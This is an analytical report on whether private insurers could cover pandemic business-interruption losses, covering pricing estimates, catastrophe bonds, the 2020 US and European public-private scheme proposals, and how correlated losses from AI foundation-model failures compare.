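The market risk premium is the largest part. Insurers of closures lose money during a recession, as lenders to companies do, so Wilhelmy assumes that investors would want the same reward from pandemic cover as from a corporate bond with the same expected loss. He takes the size of this reward, 2.35 times the expected loss, from research on bond prices. Because this reward already compensates investors for some of the frictional costs, such as those of financial distress, he reduces the frictional cost by 30%, from 2.81% to 1.97%.

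Capital accounts for 9.02 of the 12.02 percentage points, or 75% of the price. If pandemics were unrelated to recessions, the market risk premium and the 30% reduction would both disappear. The price would then be 3% plus 2.81%, or about 5.8%, so the link between closures and falling markets roughly doubles the price.

At 12% of the insured loss, the restaurant that loses $60,000 in a month's closure would pay $7,200 a year to insure one month and $21,600 to insure three. Its normal profit is $10,000 a month, so three months of cover would take 18% of its yearly profit. That would be a heavy cost for a small business, though some owners might buy one month of cover.

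The price also depends on how much pandemic cover the insurer sells. The 70% saving from diversification is plausible if pandemic cover is a small part of its business, but the saving shrinks as that part grows. Without it, the frictional cost would rise to 6.56% and the total price to 16.6%. Wilhelmy's 12% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a modest amount of cover but too low for a scheme that insured most of the economy.

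### A second estimate, from natural catastrophe insurance

Gründl and colleagues reached a similar result in a different way, building on the capital asset pricing model, a standard explanation of how investors price risk. In that model, investors want extra return for holding an asset that loses value when their other assets do, but not for a risk that they can diversify away.

The standard model describes an investment by its average return and its variance. Gründl and colleagues add skewness, which measures how lopsided the possible results are. The results of selling pandemic cover are extremely lopsided, because the insurer earns a premium in most years and loses an enormous sum in a few.

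Under the three-moment model, the premium starts with expected claims, discounted for the time before the insurer pays them. Investors then add two charges:

- The charge for covariance is higher if claims tend to be large when share prices are low, or when other pandemic claims are large.
- The charge for coskewness is higher if claims tend to be large in years when investors' whole portfolio has an extreme result.

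A pandemic policy carries both charges, but nobody has enough data to measure them directly. Gründl and colleagues therefore studied how insurers price natural catastrophes. They collected premiums and claims from 1,118 American insurers between 2001 and 2010 for policies exposed to natural disasters, including home, car damage and earthquake insurance. To find the markup, they divided premiums by what insurers later paid out. They also used county-level records of disaster losses since 1980 to estimate how bad each insurer's worst years could be.

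The median markup was about 1.7, meaning insurers charged $1.70 in premium for each dollar they paid out. Insurers that faced worse disasters charged only slightly more. A 10% higher expected shortfall went with a markup about 1.5% higher.

Gründl and colleagues applied this relationship to their hypothetical contract for workers who lose their jobs in a pandemic. They estimated a markup of 4.4 for an insurer with 1% of the market and 5.2 for one with 3%. Only about a fifth of the markups in the natural catastrophe data were that high.

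The true price could well be higher. Gründl and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because natural catastrophes have little effect on other kinds of claim, so the data include no charge for correlation between different kinds of claim. The data also include no charge for falling markets. Among 42 listed insurers, the markup was not significantly related to how closely an insurer's shares followed the market. In Wilhelmy's calculation, by contrast, the link with markets accounts for more than half of the price.

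The estimate also extends the trend far beyond the data. The largest expected shortfall for any insurer in the sample was $16.6 billion, while the pandemic contract gives an expected shortfall of $46 billion for an insurer with 1% of the market and $138 billion for one with 3%. Only about a dozen of the insurers had net assets of around $46 billion. A company that could lose all its capital on one contract would probably charge much more than the trend implies, or refuse to sell it.

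The previous section argued that these expected shortfalls are implausibly large, an error that works in the other direction by overstating the markup. Correcting them would reduce the markup proportionally much less than the losses, because the markup responds so weakly to expected shortfall. If the $46 billion were ten times too high, the markup would fall only from 4.4 to about 3.2.

Wilhelmy's price is four times the expected loss. With Gründl and colleagues' assumption of one pandemic in 100 years, his method would give a rate on line of 5.3%, or 5.3 times the expected loss. The two results agree partly by luck, because the methods include different things in the price. But both prices are well above that of most catastrophe insurance, though not so high that no firm would ever pay them.

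### Why did investors not provide the money?

In the figures Schanz and colleagues use, the world's bonds were worth more than $100 trillion and its shares about $75 trillion, while non-life insurers had $2 trillion of capital. The $4.5 trillion of output lost in 2020 would have been about 2.6% of the combined value of those bonds and shares.

But this wealth consists largely of claims on the businesses and governments that a pandemic harms. If a hotel chain's shareholders insured a restaurant chain against closure, and the restaurant chain's shareholders insured the hotels, a lockdown would leave both groups about as badly off as if they had no insurance. An independent restaurant owner would gain more, because thousands of investors could each take a tiny part of a loss that might ruin the owner. Those investors would still want a high return for the risk of losing money in a recession,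 which is why Wilhelmy's market risk premium is so large.

Investors usually take on insurance risk through catastrophe bonds. An insurer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and puts the proceeds in safe investments. Investors receive interest that includes a premium from the insurer. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money to the insurer. Because they have paid in advance, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether they can pay.

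That safeguard also limits how much cover investors can provide, since they must set aside the full amount before any disaster. Medders and Schwarcz put the market for insurance-linked securities, which includes catastrophe bonds and similar contracts, at $95–100 billion in early 2021. Covering even the low estimate of $0.4 trillion for insured closures in 2020 would have required a market at least four times as large. Investors like these securities mainly because hurricanes and earthquakes, unlike pandemics, are unrelated to the economy.

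### A policy with one buyer

Low demand was also a problem before 2020. In 2018 Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, began working with the broker Marsh and the disease-modelling company Metabiota to sell cover for outbreaks. The policy was parametric, meaning it paid when an agreed trigger was met, such as a set number of deaths or an alert from a health authority, without an adjuster assessing the damage. It was meant for businesses that need customers to come in person, such as hotels and sports venues. Only one company, an American health care provider, bought it before COVID-19.

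APCIA blames the weak demand on price, which it calls extremely high for any viral cover sold at its true cost. Schanz and colleagues put more weight on firms' tendency to underestimate pandemics. The two explanations reinforce each other. At a rate on line of 12%, a firm that thinks a pandemic has a 1% yearly chance would expect to pay twelve times what it gets back. Gründl and colleagues add that firms may expect government aid, or doubt that an insurer facing so many claims at once would pay. One product's poor sales show that lack of capital was not the only obstacle, but they are not enough to establish which reason mattered most.

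### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In July 2017 the World Bank launched a three-year scheme to help poor countries pay for their response to outbreaks. It provided up to $425 million of cover through bonds and related contracts. Investors received annual interest of up to 11.5%, partly because they had a high chance of losing money. By the end of July 2020, the scheme had paid nearly $200 million to 64 countries.

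Critics said it paid too slowly. Several conditions had to be met first, including minimum numbers of infections and deaths, spread to several countries, and a minimum duration. These conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks but also delayed money that would have been most useful early on. Others objected that catastrophe bonds were an expensive way to provide disaster relief.

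Medders and Schwarcz reply that the scheme was only a pilot. They say it was not a fair test of the market because donor governments subsidised it and the World Bank backed repayment of the bonds if no covered pandemic occurred. They believe investors could spread the cost of pandemics if bonds excluded deliberate attacks and losses that a firm could foresee and prevent once an outbreak had begun.

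They are right that the pilot is weak evidence of what investors would do without subsidies. It also covered the costs of responding to disease, not businesses' lost income. But their exclusions would mainly make the losses more random. Investors would still lose money on the bonds when their shares were falling, so they would demand a high price.

Schanz and colleagues mention a proposal by the economists Louaas and Picard for insurers to hedge pandemic losses in the stock market. A pandemic hurts some industries and helps others, so an insurer could buy investments that gain value when people stay at home and bet against those that lose value. The gains would help pay claims. Like Allianz's put options, this would use the link between pandemics and markets to protect the insurer, although someone else would have to take the other side of each trade.

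### What is on sale in 2026

Munich Re remains active in this market. In February 2026 one of its businesses at Lloyd's of London set up the Pandemic Consortium, which Munich Re (2026) says offers parametric cover for catastrophic outbreaks. Insurance Journal (2026) lists three possible triggers: the World Health Organization reports a new outbreak, it declares a public health emergency, or authorities impose restrictions in the area the policy covers.

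Modelling companies cited in the same article estimate a nearly one-in-three chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within ten years. That is about 4% a year, higher than the 3% in Wilhelmy's calculation. With his other assumptions unchanged, the rate on line would rise from 12% to about 15%.

In *Epidemic and pandemic risk solutions*, Munich Re invites companies, governments and other insurers to choose their own triggers, but warns that total capacity is limited. It also acknowledges that the whole insurance industry's balance sheets are far too small to cover the economic losses from an event like COVID-19. Munich Re therefore hopes to pass more of the risk to investors, and advertises pandemic cover to them as having "low correlation" with conventional investments.

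That description fits a local outbreak, which might close hotels in Manila without affecting share prices in New York, but not a global pandemic, as insurers' investment losses in early 2020 showed. The newest product, parametric pandemic reinsurance that Aon and Munich Re launched in November 2026, is for clients in Indonesia and the Philippines (Willard (2026), in *Aon and Munich Re launch parametric pandemic solution*). A reinsurer could balance the risk of a regional epidemic there against the risk of hurricanes in Florida, but if it sold the same cover in every country, one global outbreak could trigger all of it.

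## How much would private insurers have carried in the proposed pandemic schemes?

In 2020 insurers, their customers and an American member of Congress proposed schemes in which firms would buy pandemic cover in advance and the government would pay most of the claims. At the start, private insurers would have carried between nothing and about 10% of a COVID-sized loss. Under most of the plans, they would mainly have sold the policies and passed on the money.

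If small US firms' BI policies had covered COVID closures, three months of claims might have reached about $250 billion. The Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small businesses instead, eventually lent $792 billion, close to the $750 billion limit in two of the proposals.

### The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act

Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act in May 2020, modelling it on the federal terrorism insurance programme. Insurers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have had to offer pandemic cover with every business-interruption policy. Once the industry's losses passed $250 million, the government would pay 95% of each insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer would pay the other 5%. Government payments would stop when total losses reached $750 billion in a calendar year.

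The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation calculated that insurers would owe at least $37.75 billion at that limit, but it could not estimate the deductible. *Improving the Availability and Affordability of Pandemic Risk Insurance* (Dixon and Morikawa, 2021), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimated the deductible at $12 billion for the whole industry, or 5% of the premiums insurers earned in 2019 on the relevant kinds of policy. Insurers would therefore pay $12 billion plus 5% of the remaining $738 billion, or about $49 billion.

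The higher figure is more convincing. The Committee put insurers' deductible in the terrorism programme at $45 billion, which is 20% of eligible premiums. If the pandemic bill covered similar kinds of policy, a 5% deductible would be about $11 billion.

The deductible makes the private share larger in a small pandemic. If every insurer joined and used up its deductible, insurers would pay $12.9 billion of a $30 billion loss, or 43%. They would pay 9.6% of a $250 billion loss and 6.5% of a $750 billion loss.

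American property and casualty insurers could have afforded the maximum payment of $49 billion, which was less than the $66.2 billion they earned in 2019. That payment and the $83.1 billion they lost on investments in early 2020 would together have equalled about 16% of their capital at the start of that year.

Insurers' trade associations opposed the bill anyway, arguing that nobody can know a pandemic's extent in advance. The limit also applied separately to each calendar year, so a pandemic that reached it two years in a row would cost insurers about $98 billion. The Committee feared that too few insurers would join for the scheme to work.

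Dixon and Morikawa point out that a policy written under the bill might not pay customers for a closure at all. The bill required pandemic cover on much the same terms as cover for other events, and business-interruption policies normally require physical damage.

### The industry's own plans

The insurer Chubb disagreed with the trade associations' view that pandemics are uninsurable, and in July 2020 it proposed a two-part scheme. In the part for firms with up to 500 employees, insurers would pay 6% of the first $250 billion of losses, or $15 billion, and their share would double over 20 years. The government would pay the rest of the first $250 billion and all of the next $500 billion.

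A second programme would provide up to $400 billion for larger firms, with insurers paying up to $15 billion at first and up to $30 billion by the tenth year. Across both programmes, insurers would at first carry $30 billion of a possible $1.15 trillion, or 2.6%, and their share would eventually rise to 5.2%.

Small firms would pay premiums only for the insurers' part of the risk, while large firms would also pay a market price for the government's part. Small firms that declined cover would have to acknowledge that they could not receive other federal pandemic aid. The Committee doubted that a government would enforce this exclusion during a crisis.

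APCIA and two other trade associations proposed that insurers carry none of the loss. Under their Business Continuity Protection Program, the government would pay up to 80% of a firm's payroll, benefits and operating expenses for up to three months. Of the $60,000 the restaurant loses in a month's closure, $50,000 is continuing costs, so it would receive up to $40,000 a month. The owner would bear at least $20,000 a month, and the whole loss after the third month.

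If every small firm bought this cover, the government could owe between $612 billion and $1.03 trillion. This range follows the Committee's method of taking 80% of three months of losses, and uses APCIA's estimate of $255–431 billion in losses a month. If 43% of small firms closed, as in the survey from the first lockdowns, the cost would be about $440–495 billion. A later version of the plan would have let insurers sell extra cover and carry 10% of the losses on it, but would not have required them to offer it.

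Zurich's American business suggested a compromise in December 2020. Insurers would have to join, but they could choose to keep 0%, 5% or 10% of the risk on each policy. Zurich expected them to keep about 1% overall at first. The Business Continuity Coalition, a group of policyholders, wanted insurers to carry 5% of all losses with no upper limit. The coalition also wanted cover for cancelled events and several kinds of liability.

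### The European plans

The French insurers' association proposed a scheme called CATEX, for "exceptional catastrophes", in which private insurers and reinsurers would cover the first €2 billion of losses and the state reinsurer, CCR, would cover losses above that. The €2 billion was more than five times the €354 million that about 20 French insurers collected in business-interruption premiums in 2019.

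The private share would fall as the scheme paid more, from 10% of a €20 billion loss to 2% of a €100 billion loss. CATEX would limit losses by paying small and medium-sized firms a lump sum for continuing costs other than wages, and nothing for lost profit.

The German Insurance Association proposed a fund that would collect money from firms, either as premiums based on risk or as a compulsory flat levy. After a pandemic, the fund would pay out from its savings and any reinsurance it had bought, and the government would pay the rest. Most of the private money would therefore come from policyholders, with no fixed contribution from insurers' capital. Business representatives initially preferred a voluntary scheme, according to the OECD.

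Lloyd's of London published three designs:

- ReStart would pool capital within the Lloyd's market to cover small firms against further waves of COVID-19, without a government backstop.
- Recover Re would pay firms after an interruption and collect premiums from them over many years. The government would guarantee those premiums and might fund the first payouts.
- Black Swan Re would reinsure closures and other widespread interruptions, with a government guarantee above a private layer that started small and grew.

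Recover Re resembles a loan more than ordinary insurance, because it could pay for losses from the pandemic already under way and recover the money from later premiums.

| Proposal | Private layer | Government layer | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act | Up to $49 billion | Up to $701 billion | 9.6% of a $250 billion loss; 6.5% of $750 billion |
| Chubb, small firms | $15 billion, rising to $30 billion | $735 billion, falling to $720 billion | 6–12% of a $250 billion loss; 2–4% of $750 billion |
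| Chubb, large firms | $15 billion, rising to $30 billion | $385 billion, falling to $370 billion | 3.8–7.5% of a $400 billion loss |
| Business Continuity Protection Program | None | $612 billion to $1.03 trillion | 0% |
| Zurich | 0–10% of each policy | The rest | About 1% at first |
| Business Continuity Coalition | 5%, with no limit | 95% | 5% |
| CATEX | €2 billion | Losses above that | 10% of a €20 billion loss; 2% of €100 billion |
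| German fund | Savings from premiums or levies, plus reinsurance | Losses above that | No figure given |
| Lloyd's ReStart | All losses covered | None | 100% of an unstated amount |
| Lloyd's Recover Re | Premiums paid over many years | Guarantee, and possibly early payouts | No figure given |
| Lloyd's Black Swan Re | A small first layer that grows | Losses above that | No figure given |

Insurers' shares are percentages of what each scheme would pay, which is less than what firms would lose. The trade associations' cover, for example, would pay 80% of a firm's continuing costs for three months. If every firm closed for a year and 65% of them had this cover, it would replace about 13% of all firms' continuing costs.

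American insurers could have carried more than they offered. Chubb's plan would eventually have put $60 billion at risk, about 7% of the industry's capital at the end of 2020. But insurers would have wanted a high price for risking more.

### Selling policies and paying claims

Insurers and their agents already deal with millions of businesses, so a government could use them to sell cover and collect premiums without building a sales network. Under the trade associations' plan, the government would reimburse insurers for the costs of this work. Insurers could also enforce rules about when firms may buy, such as the plan's exclusion of anyone who bought cover less than 90 days before the emergency declaration. This rule would stop firms from waiting to buy until an outbreak had begun.

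Handling claims would be harder. The Committee warned that the industry did not have enough specialists to examine millions of claims at once. Most of the proposals therefore used parametric payments, which are triggered by an event such as a closure order. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Pandemic Risk* (2023) that such payments can often reach policyholders within days.

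Parametric payments also make insurers' skill in assessing losses much less important. A restaurant that can still sell takeaway meals might receive the same amount as one that must close completely. A travel agency whose customers disappear might receive nothing if the closure order does not name its industry. The trade associations did not explain how their scheme would handle either case.

One benefit of having insurers share the losses, according to Dixon and Morikawa, is that it gives them more reason to look for fraud. But an insurer with a 5% share saves only $5,000 by detecting a false claim for $100,000, and the investigation could easily cost more than that.

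Insurers can also set prices according to risk, but several plans would have made little use of this. The trade associations wanted every firm to pay the same percentage of its revenue, so a law firm whose staff could work from home would pay the same rate as a restaurant and have good reason not to buy. Charging the restaurant its full expected cost would deter the restaurant instead. GAO concluded that premiums based on the true risk would probably be unaffordable, so either approach would need large subsidies to attract many buyers.

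### Why prevention incentives are weak

A fire insurer can offer a discount for sprinklers because they reduce fire damage. But a restaurant owner cannot prevent a lockdown, and a closure order applies equally to restaurants with good and bad ventilation. Some precautions increase the insured loss. Dixon and Morikawa give the example of a restaurant that removes seats during an outbreak. This may reduce infections, but it also reduces revenue, so an insurer would have reason to raise the premium.

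Such precautions mostly benefit other people, so public health rules are a more direct way to encourage them. The trade associations' plan would have required firms to follow federal health guidance to receive payment. A government could attach the same condition to direct aid.

Firms have more control over how much they lose once a closure begins. They can prepare for remote work, find additional suppliers or develop a delivery business. The OECD suggests that insurers could require continuity plans or offer discounts for them. Parametric cover would also encourage such preparation, because a firm that kept trading would receive its fixed payment as well as its earnings. That incentive would weaken if the scheme made firms return any payment above their losses, as the trade associations' plan might have had to.

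These measures would help offices much more than cinemas or hotels. The schemes could therefore reduce some firms' losses but would have little effect on whether a pandemic happened or whether governments closed businesses.

### Insurance or direct aid?

Private insurers would have carried around 5% of the loss, so the choice between insurance and direct aid is mainly about how to spend public money. Insurance sets the rules in advance. Marsh McLennan, a broker that stood to gain from such a scheme, argued that a public-private programme would be fairer and more efficient than crisis loans and grants, and would let firms know what funding to expect.

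That certainty could matter most in the first weeks, when employers decide whether to keep their staff. If it also led governments to order closures sooner, it might shorten the pandemic.

The Paycheck Protection Program weakens the argument about speed, because it began lending in April 2020, within weeks of the first closures. It also reached about 76% of small businesses. Dixon and Morikawa modelled simplified versions of three insurance schemes, and participation was lower in all three.

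| Scheme | Yearly premium for a small or medium-sized firm | Share of these firms buying cover |
|---|---|---|
| Business Continuity Protection Program | $442 | 65% |
| Chubb | $1,060 | 42% |
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act | $1,630 | 32% |

The trade associations' scheme was the cheapest partly because the government would carry all the risk, so premiums would not have to pay for private capital. APCIA, one of the scheme's sponsors, helped fund the study. The large price gap also depends on assuming that insurers would expect a pandemic every five years, which might make sense if the scheme covered new variants of COVID-19. If insurers expected one every 30 years, all three premiums would fall between $389 and $502.

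Even a low price might not persuade many owners to buy coverage. A restaurant industry representative told GAO that restaurants with little cash would often prefer to spend it on something else. Others might expect free aid, especially after receiving it in 2020. If the government did help uninsured firms on similar terms, firms that had paid premiums would have gained little.

Direct aid was paid out quickly, which made it vulnerable to errors and fraud. GAO cites an official estimate of $29 billion in improper payments by the Paycheck Protection Program, equal to 3.7% of its lending. But insurance also costs money to sell and administer, even in years without a pandemic. Dixon and Morikawa found that the trade associations' scheme compared well with the Paycheck Protection Program on administrative costs, but that schemes giving insurers some of the risk did so only if pandemics were frequent.

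Direct aid is also easier to adapt, because legislators can change it once they know which industries are suffering and for how long. An insurance scheme has to define its payments before anyone knows what the next disease will be like. Under the trade associations' plan, a single presidential declaration could have committed the government to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Committee recommended that a modest version of the trade associations' programme pay firms immediately for a short time, while Congress designed larger and more specific aid. This division is sensible because rules set in advance are most useful in the first weeks and flexibility matters more later.

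However, a government could arrange aid in advance without private capital or even premiums. It could pass a law that provided automatic aid for the first month of a closure and pay it through banks or tax offices. An association of insurance agents that helped design the Business Continuity Protection Program told Congress that the scheme would work more like a Paycheck Protection Program arranged in advance than like insurance, according to IA Magazine's *Big 'I' Testifies Before Congress on Pandemic Risk*.

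### What became of the proposals

None of the American schemes took effect. Maloney's bill did not become law, and GAO confirmed in December 2023 that the plans from Chubb, Zurich, the trade associations and the policyholders' coalition were still only proposals. The Business Continuity Coalition (2022) was still campaigning two years into the pandemic. In April 2023 the association of American state insurance regulators endorsed the idea of a federal mechanism for pandemic BI cover, as Hennosy reported in the trade magazine Rough Notes, but Congress did not create one.

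In France, a government working group was considering CATEX alongside other ideas and had not published a formal proposal by early 2021. British insurers had planned to submit a design for a government-backed reinsurer, Pandemic Re, in late 2020. A Geneva Association study, *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026), examines 14 public-private schemes. They include French, German and British schemes for other disasters, but none covers pandemics.

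Some large organisations have started to insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they set up to cover their own risks. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sports, received $270 million from insurers after it cancelled its 2020 championships. It formed a captive in March 2022, after event cancellation cover became scarce and expensive. A small restaurant has too little money to do the same.

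The OECD still sees a place for public-private insurance, but mainly for risks that "occur more frequently" than global pandemics, according to Insurance News' *OECD calls for catastrophe loss backstops*. Schernberg expects private insurers to carry 0–5% of the losses in any pandemic scheme, and perhaps 10% after two decades of building capital. Governments may hesitate to guarantee the rest because they would still need to provide emergency aid. Schernberg thinks the most that is realistic is short-term, state-backed cash support for small and medium-sized firms, distributed by insurers.

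## Would an AI catastrophe produce losses of the same kind?

Some AI catastrophes would produce losses much like those of 2020. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, governments would probably close businesses again, and firms would lose income. An AI-driven attack on a payments system could also interrupt firms in many countries at once. A defect in a widely used AI model might lead to thousands of claims, but many would be lawsuits, which require proof of fault and take years. No AI incident had caused mass claims by late 2026, so the closest real test is a software failure from 2024.

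### Three kinds of catastrophe

Many companies build their products on a few foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers account for more than 80% of deployments. The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and would gain from more demand for such insurance, though the co-authors also include people from universities, insurers and AI developers.

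A defect in a foundation model could cause losses in two ways. If the model stopped working, firms that rely on it would lose income immediately, and some could claim on cyber insurance or contingent BI cover. If it kept working but gave wrong answers, people might not notice for months. Trout and colleagues point out that faulty agents often seem to work normally while producing plausible errors. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the examples of a repeated error in medical diagnoses and a bias in hiring decisions. Patients and job applicants would sue the hospitals and employers that had used the model, and those organisations would claim on their liability insurance.

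The table shows the likely pattern of losses for each form of defect, for a cyberattack on shared infrastructure, and for a pandemic.

| Event | Policies most exposed | Countries affected | Insurers' investments | Speed of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops working | Cyber; contingent BI | Wherever firms use the model | AI companies' shares fall | Hours or days |
| Model gives wrong answers | Professional, product and general liability | The same, but claims depend on local law | AI companies' shares fall once the defect is known | Months or years |
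| Cyberattack on a payments system | Cyber | Many, through payments and supply chains | Wider fall if the disruption lasts | Days, with a recovery of years |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Life, health, workers' compensation, event cancellation, trade credit | Nearly all | General fall in shares and corporate bonds | Weeks |

Insurers still lack detailed loss scenarios for a defective model, and Trout and colleagues urge risk modellers to develop them. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for events that cause losses below roughly $50 billion, such as the failure of a major AI supplier, and almost none for larger events, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism. They put American losses at about $150 billion from the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion from COVID-19, in 2026 dollars. The COVID-19 figure is about two-thirds of a year's US output, so it presumably counts deaths and ill health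 as well as lost income.

Trout and colleagues also warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of US GDP over five years if insurers withdrew cover, firms stopped adopting AI, regulators reacted strongly and investors sold their shares in AI companies. The fall in share prices would reduce insurers' capital. But most of the lost GDP would not lead to insurance claims, because firms do not insure against slower economic growth.

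The main published scenario for a cyberattack, from Lloyd’s (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, is an attack that disables a major payments system and costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States and $470 billion in China. The $3.5 trillion is an average over three levels of severity, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion according to Infosecurity Magazine. Much of the damage reaches firms that were not attacked. Lloyd’s' *Counting the economic cost* describes disrupted supply chains and a fall in consumer confidence. The researchers put the chance of such an attack at about 3.3%, or once in 30 years, according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

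The scenario does not depend on AI, but AI could make such attacks more frequent. William Altman of the modelling company CyberCube explained to CSIS's readers that ransomware used to require a paid team, which limited how many attacks were worthwhile.

Lloyd's acknowledged that cyber insurers would pay only a small part of the $3.5 trillion (*Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion*, Insurance Journal, 2023). Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers 1–10% of cyber losses in general. At that rate, insurers would owe $35–350 billion, or 2 to 22 times the $16 billion they collect in cyber premiums each year. The upper end is unlikely, because policies have limits and many firms in the scenario would have no valid claim. Even a $350 billion loss would be well below the $1.6–2 trillion in capital that the world's P&C insurers held in 2020, though it could ruin insurers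 that specialise in cyber.

A pandemic would cost more. Lloyd's (2024) estimated average losses of $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range of $7.3–41.7 trillion, mainly from lockdowns and travel restrictions. That average is only about half of the $28 trillion that the International Monetary Fund estimated for COVID-19 through 2025, so it does not describe an unusually severe pandemic. The probability of a pandemic is even less certain than the size of the losses. Lloyd's expected loss of $396 billion implies a 2.9% chance within five years, while the modelling companies that expect a nearly one-in-three chance within ten years imply about 18% within five.

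A restaurant loses the same income whether the virus that closes it came from an animal or a laboratory. But an AI-assisted pandemic could lead to different insurance disputes. If someone released the virus deliberately, insurers might apply terrorism exclusions as well as the communicable disease exclusions they added after 2020. Victims might also sue the AI's developer, whereas a natural outbreak has no comparable defendant.

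### Why one mistake could lead to 10,000 claims

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both build on this remark. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public descriptions. They concluded that dependence on a few foundation models was the clearest new problem for insurers, and that most of the other threats resembled risks insurers already knew from cyber or liability cover.

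CSIS compares an AI catastrophe with terrorism, nuclear accidents and pandemics, and says private insurers have needed a federal backstop for all three. Congress never created one for pandemics, but the comparison is useful because each of these risks can cause losses too large or too concentrated for ordinary risk pooling.

In 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that flaws in shared AI models could cause losses across industries and countries at once, without the geographic limits of a storm (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, made a similar point that year in a report written with Armilla, a company that sells AI insurance (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*).

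This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these organisations sell insurance advice or AI cover, two of the works rely on the same remark, and none measures how correlated AI losses are. The reasoning is still sound, because a developer can update a model for thousands of customers at once, whereas human employees make their mistakes separately.

Suppose the 10,000 firms from the section on pooling are divided equally among three AI developers, and a defect at one developer costs each of its customers $100,000. Each firm again has a 3% yearly chance of losing that amount, so the expected loss across all firms is still $30 million. If the developers fail independently, then in 99% of years no more than one will have a defect.

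| What causes the losses | Claims to prepare for | Capital needed | Capital as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fires | $34 million | $4 million | 0.13 |
| Disasters in 20 separate regions | $150 million | $120 million | 4 |
| Defects at three AI developers | $333 million | $303 million | 10 |
| One closure order for all firms | $1 billion | $970 million | 32 |

In this example, insuring against AI defects takes more than twice as much capital as insuring against regional disasters, but less than a third as much as insuring against closure orders. An insurer can spread its policies much more evenly across 20 regions than across three developers.

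The figure could be too low because developers may not fail independently. Araullo cites a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, that similar models can lead to correlated losses even when different companies supply them. If one weakness affected all three developers' models, the insurer would again need $970 million.

But the example also assumes that a defect harms every customer equally. Firms use different versions of a model for different tasks and add their own safeguards. An error in medical advice would not affect a law firm. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several developers' models. The models had similar abilities, but the results differed greatly, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards. Results could differ as much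 between two companies offering financial advice through the same model if only one checked the model's answers.

If a defect harmed only a tenth of one developer's customers, the insurer would face about $33 million in claims instead of $333 million. The share of policyholders harmed varies much less with closure orders, since they apply to every restaurant in a city whatever precautions it has taken.

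### Does generative AI fail the test of insurability?

In October 2025 the Geneva Association assessed generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria. CSIS relies on this assessment but reports it inconsistently. Its two lists of the three criteria that generative AI fails both include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but the third is loss frequency in one list and average loss amount in the other. CSIS also describes all six remaining criteria as at risk in one place, but elsewhere says one of them raises little concern.

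The Geneva Association's original assessment is more cautious. The association calls its evaluation "inherently subjective" and offers it as a basis for discussion. It says all the major problems are actuarial, which is consistent with both of CSIS's lists. It also expects that losses will become frequent enough to assess in the medium term, so average loss amount seems more likely to be the third criterion that fails.

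The Geneva Association's concern about maximum loss is similar to the one about pandemics. Faulty or malicious computer code could disrupt many services at once, and the claims could exceed what insurers can pay. The Association adds that AI losses can spread quickly between policyholders and affect several kinds of insurance at the same time.

Information asymmetry is a much bigger problem for AI cover than it was for pandemic cover. An insurer could easily confirm that a restaurant was open to the public and that an order had closed it, but it cannot easily find out which AI models a company uses, what it uses them for, or whether anyone checks the results. A company with poor controls therefore has more reason to buy cover than a careful one, and the insurer may charge both the same price. Audits and technical tests could reduce this problem, but they would not prevent thousands of claims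 from arriving together.

Average loss amount is hard to estimate because AI can cause so many kinds of loss. CSIS illustrates this with four cases that it attributes to the same failure, a system confidently producing false content:

- Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information.
- Criminals used fake images of executives to defraud the engineering firm Arup of $25 million.
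- Google faced a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries.
- The AI developer Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Only the first and third fit that description. The second was a deliberate fraud, and the fourth concerned a model's training material. The list is good evidence that insurers should price AI risks separately, but it does not show that any of them is impossible to price.

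The Geneva Association's assessment only partly supports the comparison with 2020. It covers risks to commercial firms from generative AI in general, including copyright claims and regulatory fines, most of which would not happen all at once. Some of its objections reflect a lack of data about a new technology. Insurers can gather such data with experience, as they did for cyber insurance over roughly 20 years, but data on worldwide lockdowns may take centuries to accumulate.

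### Proving fault takes time

A firm can claim on its business-interruption policy without showing that anyone was to blame for its loss, whereas liability insurance pays only if someone else has a valid claim against the policyholder. A person injured by an AI error must find a defendant, prove that the error caused the injury, and usually prove negligence or a defective product.

Suppose a clinic pays an AI developer $50,000 a year for a model that helps with diagnoses. The model makes an error that injures a patient, who sues the clinic and wins $2 million. The clinic's insurer pays that sum, up to the policy's limit, and might then try to recover it from the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and that other developers offer similar terms. Under such a contract, the insurer could recover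 at most $50,000.

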